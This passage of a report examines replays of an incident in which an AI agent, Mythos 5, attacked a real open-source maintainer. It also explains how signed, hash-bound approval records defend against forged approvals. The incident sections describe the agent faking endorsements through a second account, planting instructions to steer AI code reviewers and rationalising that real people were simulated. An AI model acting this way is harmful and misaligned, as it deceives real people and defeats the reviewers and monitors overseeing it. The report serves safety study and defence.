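In both cases, apparently separate accounts pressed a maintainer, and somebody outside the project exposed the malicious code by noticing what it did. But the XZ campaign took more than two years. The accounts that pressed Collin in 2022 argued for a new maintainer and did not vouch for malicious code, so a sceptic had nothing in the software to test at that stage. Mythos 5 worked for about a day and a half, through new accounts with no record of useful contributions, which made it much easier to distrust. An agent that built up several helpful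 identities over months would be harder to catch, and it could probably build them more cheaply than a person could.

### Replaying the attack

On 23 October 2026, AISI and Anthropic each published an investigation of the incident. AISI (2026) describes the question as one of alignment, meaning whether a model reliably acts as intended and respects the limits people set for it. Both teams restarted the agent from chosen points in its record and simulated the responses of websites and other tools, so nothing the agent did in these reruns reached the real internet.

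Anthropic varied the starting point and edited the record. The results, as Bot Mutiny reports them, were:

| Starting point | Edit to the record | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Early | None | Began the attack in 83% of replays |
| Early | The model's reasoning mentions possible harm to real people | Began the attack in 13% |
| Middle or late | None | Stopped of its own accord in 2% |
| Middle or late | The record shows that the developers are real | Stopped in 5% |

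Evidence of real victims hardly changed the model's behavior once the attack was under way, although a thought about harm made a large difference before it began. Anthropic suggests that the model builds up a kind of "momentum". If so, a monitor is most useful when it intervenes before the agent first contacts an outsider.

AISI's full report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), describes an experiment that started just before the agent submitted the malicious code. The researchers added as many as 16 pieces of information to the summary that replaces the agent's history when a session gets too long. These suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test, or that the agent was on the real internet. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 added.

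The researchers then added a section telling the model not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples (12%, Wilson interval 4% to 30%). Developers usually put such limits in the system prompt or the user's message, where the model might have obeyed them more reliably.

The two investigations' findings on whether mentioning real people helps seem to conflict, but they come from different changes made at different stages. Anthropic's effective edit added a worry about harm to the model's own reasoning before the model had settled on the attack. Järviniemi and colleagues added facts to a summary when the attack was about to begin, with little effect. Anthropic's later edits, which were more like those additions, also had little effect.

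#### Saying one thing and doing another

Järviniemi and colleagues also asked the models directly about the situation. After about four edits, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm real people and was outside the exercise. Tech Times UK's *AI Showed No Mercy, Continuing Its Cyberattack* (2026) notes that the researchers asked these questions separately from the runs where the model continued its task. The finding is therefore that the model's answers when questioned conflict with its actions during the task, not that it admitted the harm and then attacked in the same conversation.

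Six of the seven models tested this way (Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1, Opus 4.8, Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5) often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would cause harm. The result depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between what the models said and what they did was clear in only three of them, Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Still, a model that answers a question about harm correctly may not apply that answer during a long task.

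### Did the agent think its targets were real?

The evidence in the original record is mixed. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* quotes parts of it. Early on, the agent ruled out one method because real-world harm was "completely off the table". It then wavered over whether it was in a simulation. It eventually wrote, "This is happening on real GitHub, so the consequences are genuine," but carried on with the attack.

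In the replays by Järviniemi and colleagues, the models explicitly considered harm to real people or systems in only 11% to 57% of the runs in which they attacked, depending on the model. When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for concluding that the person was simulated. For example, it took the project's CLAUDE.md file as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, but human developers who use AI coding assistants keep such files too.

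The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that the maintainer was simulated, and Mythos 5 used them more often than any other model they tested. The researchers found no clearly invalid arguments that the maintainer was real, whereas ordinary confusion should produce some mistakes in each direction. This one-sidedness supports what AISI calls "motivated reasoning", in which the model wrongly concludes that its approach is safe and acceptable instead of weighing the evidence properly.

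It is not proof, however. The agent was working on an artificial network in an artificial exercise, so it had some reason to expect the people to be artificial too, and that expectation alone could bias its mistakes in one direction. AISI also says it cannot tell whether the reasoning caused the attack or only justified a plan the agent was already following.

The agent's plan to time the comments shows that it was trying to make the two accounts look unconnected, but how dishonest this was depends on what it believed about the maintainer. It may have taken the maintainer for a character in the exercise and thought the deception was allowed. If it believed the maintainer was a real person, it was lying to someone who had never agreed to take part.

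### Why newer models behaved better

In Anthropic's replays, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, but no newer model, including Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, did so more than 13% of the time. Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may be part of the reason. AISI is less sure, because newer Anthropic models are also more likely to write in their reasoning that they may be being evaluated. Järviniemi and colleagues found that models that suspect this generally don't attack, and think it may partly explain why Opus 5.5 never attacked in their replays. If so, the low rates may be a poor guide to what these models do when they don't suspect a test.

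The method may also favour the newer models. They continued a record that Mythos 5 had produced, and a model may be more likely to abandon another model's plan than its own. Anthropic lists the use of another model's record among the limits of its comparison.

Anthropic and AISI both tested Mythos 5.1. It seldom began the attack in Anthropic's replays, but it often carried out the attack in AISI's, which started just before the malicious code was submitted. Whatever made it more cautious about starting the attack did not reliably make it stop an attack already under way.

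Newer models do not always behave better. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a separate set of simulations run before OpenAI released the model. GPT-6 Astra attacked more often in them than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, and it also created fake identities. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their replays because it was too aware of being in a simulation for them to trust the results.

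A model that suspects a test may therefore attack targets because it thinks they are simulated, or hold back because it thinks someone is checking its conduct. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to take bad behaviour seriously even when a model says it is in a simulation. Mythos 5 described real people as simulated, and some models also say they are in a simulation during ordinary use.

Comparing old and new models only in runs where neither mentions a test would help separate the explanations. But a model may suspect a test without mentioning it, and runs without that suspicion may differ in other ways. Monitoring real work would give better evidence, though serious attacks there may be too rare to measure easily.

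### Faked endorsements and AI reviewers

The incident shows that an agent can fake an endorsement without anyone suggesting it, and can use that endorsement to answer a specific objection. It doesn't show how often agents would do this in ordinary programming. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, quoted by Scientific American, objects to describing the agent as having gone rogue: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Human hackers often deceive people, so an agent given a hacking exercise may treat deception as part of the job. The case is therefore weaker evidence about how an agent would behave when asked to fix a bug. Anthropic says it had not seen this kind of social engineering against real people in any earlier incident or internal test.

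The incident also doesn't show that a fake endorsement can fool an AI reviewer. The agent tried to persuade humans, who refused. It also tried to reach AI readers with the false bot message about the approved pull request and hidden instructions for coding agents. In five of eight other runs that Anthropic examined, Mythos 5 expected an AI to review its code and tried to include instructions that would steer the verdict. No public account describes an AI reviewer accepting the false approval or following those instructions.

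The closest example of an AI reader being misled comes from an earlier incident at Anthropic. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, a monitor that Anthropic runs on records afterwards would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's conduct in that incident, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look justified. The reasoning could mislead the monitor without being written for that purpose, because the monitor treated it as evidence.

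Anthropic says the safeguards on Fable 5, a model it offers to the public, would have flagged the July attack immediately if they had been on. The two statements concern different incidents and safeguards, so both can be true. A monitor that reads only the agent's actions, as Claude Code's checker does, would also have had a simpler task in July, which was to assess why an agent solving a puzzle in a simulated network needed a second GitHub account.

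## Signed approval records that a reviewer can check

The second account that Mythos 5 used in July could post a comment vouching for the malicious code. On a project that uses GitHub's required reviews, that comment would not have counted as an approval, because GitHub counts approvals only from accounts that the project has given write permission. GitHub records each counted approval in its own database, so a reviewer can look it up instead of judging whether a claim of approval sounds true.

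Most of the tools for making and checking such records are older than AI code review. They include GitHub's protected branches and signed commits; in-toto, a format for signed statements; and SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a standard for producing software securely.

### From an approval to a merge

Most projects release their software from one main branch. According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, administrators can protect a branch so that changes reach it only through a pull request with a set number of approvals. Suppose Ana has rewritten the online shop's database query, and Ben, a colleague with write permission, reviews the change. When every safeguard is turned on, the approval goes through five steps.

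1. Ben approves one exact version. Git, the system that stores the project's history, identifies each saved version, or commit, by a hash, which is a long number computed from its contents. Suppose the hash of Ana's version begins with 7c1e.
2. GitHub records the approval. The entry, described in GitHub's *REST API endpoints for pull request reviews*, contains Ben's account name and number, the state "APPROVED", the time and the commit's hash. Ben can edit the text of the review later but can't delete the review.
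3. A program turns the entry into an attestation, which is a signed, machine-readable statement that a named party did a named thing to an exact version of a file.
4. A policy program checks that the signature comes from the expected source, that the hash matches the version Ana wants to merge, that Ben had the authority to approve it, and that Ben didn't write it.
5. The policy program reports the result to GitHub, which refuses the merge if the check failed.

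The attestation format comes from in-toto, whose framework is still under development. In-toto's *Statement layer specification* gives each statement a subject, which lists the item's hash, and a predicate, which holds details such as Ben's approval. Programs match statements to items only by hash.

The system that recorded the approval usually signs it, rather than Ben, so the signature guarantees that this system received an approval from Ben's account. *gittuf a signed log for git refs* (2026) describes one such system, gittuf, which keeps a signed log of changes to a project's branches. Its GitHub App records pull request approvals as attestations. Users can check the log with keys held outside GitHub.

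pkg.go.dev's *predicate* (2026) documents another program, which collects evidence of human review from GitHub so that people can check a finished build. Its developers invented their own format because neither in-toto nor SLSA defines one for code review. A policy program written for one of these formats therefore can't automatically read the other.

The policy program's result is also a claim of approval that somebody could forge. Any person or program with write permission can set the result of a check on GitHub, unless an administrator requires that result to come from a particular app. GitHub also lets a skipped check satisfy a merge requirement, so the policy program should report a failure whenever it can't finish. By default, a protected branch's restrictions don't apply to the project's administrators.

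### What one changed line does

A good hash function gives completely different results for nearly identical texts. Git mostly uses one called SHA-1. The SHA-1 hash of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" begins with 2fd4e1c6, and replacing "dog" with "cog" gives one that begins with de9f2c7f.

Suppose that after Ben approves the change, Ana edits one line so that the query again includes whatever the visitor typed. Git gives the new version a new hash, beginning with e05b. Ben's record still contains 7c1e, so the policy program finds no approval for the new version and blocks the merge until someone reviews it.

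If the approval had been only a comment above the query, with a ticket number, the comment would have remained after the edit. The ticket might be genuine, but it would apply to the query as it was before the edit.

| Event | Comment citing a ticket | Record tied to a hash |
|---|---|---|
| The author edits the code after approval | Looks as valid as before | No longer matches the code |
| Someone copies it to different code | Looks as valid as before | Does not match the other code |
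| Someone wants to invent one | Needs only a keyboard | Needs a signing key or an authorised account |
| The reviewer withdraws the approval | Remains until someone deletes it | Fails if the policy program checks for withdrawals |

GitHub can record the set of changes that a reviewer approved and dismiss the approval if that set changes, but for human approvals an administrator has to turn this setting on. OpenSSF's *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved* recommends doing so, because an attacker could otherwise add dangerous code just before the merge. A weaker setting requires someone other than the person who made the latest changes to approve them, but leaves older approvals in place.

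Merging complicates the comparison, because some ways of merging create a new commit with a new hash even when the files Ben approved are unchanged. A policy program can instead compare the hash of the files alone, which Git also computes. But then an old approval would match again if somebody restored last year's files, including any flaws the team has fixed since. SLSA's *Source*, the part of the standard that covers source code, addresses this by tying each approval to a context, such as one branch of one project. If someone moves reviewed code elsewhere, it needs another review.

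GitHub once had a gap of this kind. It combined approvals across pull requests, which made it possible to merge into a protected branch without an approved pull request. *Security enhancements to required approvals on pull requests* (2023) announced that GitHub would stop doing this.

The choice of hash function also matters, because in 2017 researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash. An in-toto statement can list several hashes for one item, and a match on any one of them is enough, so a policy program gets the protection of a stronger hash only if it rejects matches on weaker ones.

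### What a signed commit adds

A signed commit is evidence of who made a version, but not of who approved it. The signature is still useful because anyone can put another person's name on a commit. *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub* (Sharma and Kancherla, 2025) describes how an attacker could use this to make malicious code look like a legitimate developer's work. A reviewer who checks for that developer's signature can detect the deception if the attacker doesn't have the developer's key.

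A valid signature is not enough to prove approval, because an attacker can create a key and sign with it. *Building a Secure Software Supply Chain with GNU Guix* (2022) describes a system that accepts only signatures from authorised developers. The system takes the list of authorised keys from the previous commit, so an attacker can't get a commit accepted by adding their own key to the list in that same commit. The signer could still be either the author or someone who applied the author's work after a review, and the signature alone doesn't show which.

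*Git Hash Chain Malleability* (Ginesin, 2026) shows that an attacker without the signer's key can change how a commit's signature is encoded. This produces a second commit with the same files, the same message and a valid signature, but a different hash. GitHub marks both commits as "Verified".

This does not let an attacker transfer Ben's approval to different code. The twin has no approval under its own hash, so a policy program that checks for approved hashes will require a new review. A program that keeps a list of forbidden hashes would let the twin of a banned commit through. Projects should therefore use hashes to recognise approved versions and not rely on them to recognise bad ones.

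### What the record proves

If the platform and the keys are secure, the record proves that Ben's account approved version 7c1e at a certain time. It doesn't prove that Ben was honest or competent, or that he decided independently. It also doesn't show what Ben looked for, since SLSA recommends that reviews cover security but doesn't require it.

A reviewer's carelessness can reduce the value of a genuine approval more than theft does. In the earlier example, one honest approval raised the odds that a change was safe from 4:1 to 12:1. If attackers also control the reviewer's account for 10% of malicious changes, the probability that a malicious change gets approval rises from 0.3 to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.37, and an approval raises the odds only to 9.7:1.

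Anthropic's figures on permission requests give a rough guide to how a careless reviewer might behave. If a code reviewer approved changes as readily as the users and testers in those figures, passing 97% of safe changes and 86.4% of malicious ones, an approval would raise the odds that a change is safe only from 4 to 1 to about 4.5 to 1. People may read pull requests more carefully than permission requests, but a signature can't show whether they did.

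#### Stolen credentials

If someone steals Ben's login, every step works as designed and produces a valid record of an approval Ben never gave. Two measures against this are to forbid login methods vulnerable to phishing and to forbid access tokens that work for anyone who holds them, but SLSA lists these only as ideas for future versions.

An AI agent can cause the same problem without stealing anything. GitHub lets programs submit approvals using a token with the right permission, so an agent using Ben's token could approve a colleague's change in Ben's name. A project should give its agents their own accounts, without permission to approve changes.

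After a theft, the team can use the records to list everything the account has approved since then and review it again. gittuf includes a command for dismissing a recorded approval. According to GitHub's *About commit signature verification*, a signed commit keeps its "Verified" badge even after the owner revokes the key, so a policy program should also check when the key became unsafe.

#### Insiders

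The SLSA standard uses two-person review to protect against malicious insiders. Version 1.2, which SLSA (2025) announced that November, introduced requirements for source code at four levels. Level 1 requires a version control system, level 2 a reliable history with signed evidence of how each version was created, and level 3 continuous enforcement of the project's rules. At level 4, two trusted people must agree to every change to a protected branch.

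The author can be one of the two trusted people, so an insider's change may need approval from only one other reviewer. If the author isn't trusted, two trusted reviewers must approve the change. Reviewers must always approve the final version, including anything the author added during the review.

The rule fails if both people are dishonest or one person controls both accounts. It also depends on whom the project trusts. In the XZ Utils case, Jia Tan had become a co-maintainer, so an approval from that account would have been genuine.

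SLSA defines a short summary in which a platform reports the level a version meets, but the list of permitted values stops at level 3, which looks like an oversight. So someone who wants to confirm that a version had two reviewers may have to read the detailed records as well.

### How an AI reviewer should use the record

An ordinary program should do the lookup, because comparing two hashes gives an exact answer that no wording in the pull request can change. An AI reviewer should treat every approval claim in prose as unverified, whether it is in a comment, a description, a log or an agent's message. If the program finds a matching record, the reviewer can rely on that record instead of the claim.

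The program should pass on only what the platform itself wrote, such as the account number, the hash and the time. The text of a review can be edited later and could itself contain planted claims. People also choose their own account names, so a stranger could pick one that resembles a security team's.

A missing record doesn't prove that an author lied. Ben may have looked at the code on Ana's screen and never clicked "approve". The lookup can also fail for technical reasons. According to the *predicate* documentation, GitHub may return only open pull requests for a version outside the project's main branch, even if reviewers approved the change in a pull request that has since closed. Its developers treat this result as incomplete evidence, not as proof that nobody reviewed the change. The merge should still wait, but the author may only need to ask for a recorded review.

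Even a genuine approval could do harm if the AI reviewer reads it before examining the code. Liu and Gao found that models often accepted a specific assurance from a trusted tool without checking it, and an AI reviewer might accept "the security team approved this version" in the same way. The AI's verdict would also no longer be independent of Ben's.

It is safer for the AI reviewer to judge the code without knowing who approved it, while the policy program checks Ben's approval separately. The project then merges the change only if both the code and the approval pass.

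An AI monitor sometimes needs the approval record, for example to decide whether an agent may merge a change. The program should report a narrow fact, such as that Ben's account approved version 7c1e for the main branch, and not that the change is safe. Permission to merge also doesn't cover deployment. Claude Code's checker has the same problem with the scope of users' requests.

### When the approver is Copilot

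GitHub's changelog entry *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (1 September 2026) introduced Copilot approvals that can count toward merging, so an AI reviewer can now be a source of these records. Every Copilot review now also assesses whether the pull request is ready to approve, but that assessment doesn't count toward merging by itself.

Administrators control Copilot's approvals for an enterprise, an organisation or a single project, and can choose which files it may approve. New commits cancel its approval. The changelog has no figures on how often Copilot approves flawed code.

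Suppose a false claim in a pull request misleads Copilot into approving it. GitHub then accurately records that Copilot approved that exact version at that time. A policy program would have ignored the claim itself, but it accepts the resulting approval because the record is valid and the hash matches.

This is a realistic concern. In tests by Alexopoulos and colleagues, misleading descriptions got vulnerable changes past Copilot, though that was before GitHub introduced approvals, and the product has probably changed since. An attacker could also try out changes on Copilot elsewhere before submitting one. If the attacker can nearly always find a version that Copilot approves, its approval is hardly any evidence that the change is safe, although its reviews may still catch honest mistakes.

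According to GitHub's documentation, Copilot reads a project's custom instructions from the branch under review, so that developers can test new instructions before merging them. The author of a change can therefore also change what Copilot is told to look for. Guix, by contrast, takes its list of authorised keys from the version before the change.

Copilot also doesn't review certain files, including some that list a project's outside packages. An attacker may need to change only one such file to add a malicious package. Administrators should not let Copilot approve changes to these files or to the instruction files.

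Copilot can't be one of the two reviewers at SLSA level 4, because SLSA defines a "trusted person" as a human. SLSA also defines a "trusted robot", which a project may exempt from two-person review. SLSA's examples are simple tools, such as a bot that moves code between projects, and it requires that no single person can influence the robot's identity or code. This rule may not strictly exclude Copilot, because Copilot's instructions aren't its code, but a reviewer that takes instructions from the author's branch doesn't fit the rule's purpose.

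A project that lets Copilot approve changes could raise the number of required approvals by one, so that as many people must still approve each change. It can also require approval from particular people for changes to the riskiest files. GitHub's *Required reviewer rule is now generally available* (2026) gives the example of requiring two reviews from the security team for any change to the files that handle logins. For a typo fix in a help page, Copilot's approval alone may be enough, though GitHub advises supplementing Copilot's feedback with a human review.

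### What nobody seems to have measured

As of early December 2026, there seems to be no published experiment on whether signed approval records protect AI reviewers from planted approval claims. Part of the defence hardly needs testing, because if the merge depends on a hash comparison, a false comment can't supply the missing approval, however persuasive it is.

Signed records have an uncertain effect on the AI reviewer's own judgment, because the false comment may still be in the text it reads. Telling the model that the claim is unverified may not be enough. Liu and Gao relabelled assurances this way and found no significant improvement on new functions.

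A useful experiment would give a model the same code under four conditions: no approval claim, a false claim, a false claim with a lookup result showing no record, and a genuine record. It would need both flawed and harmless code to measure misses and false alarms. The third condition would show whether the lookup cancels the effect of the false claim, and the fourth would show whether a real approval makes the model less careful.

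Researchers would also need to study how projects configure these systems. An approval record gives little protection if administrators can bypass the branch's rules, if old approvals still count after new commits are added, or if anyone with write permission can set the policy program's result.
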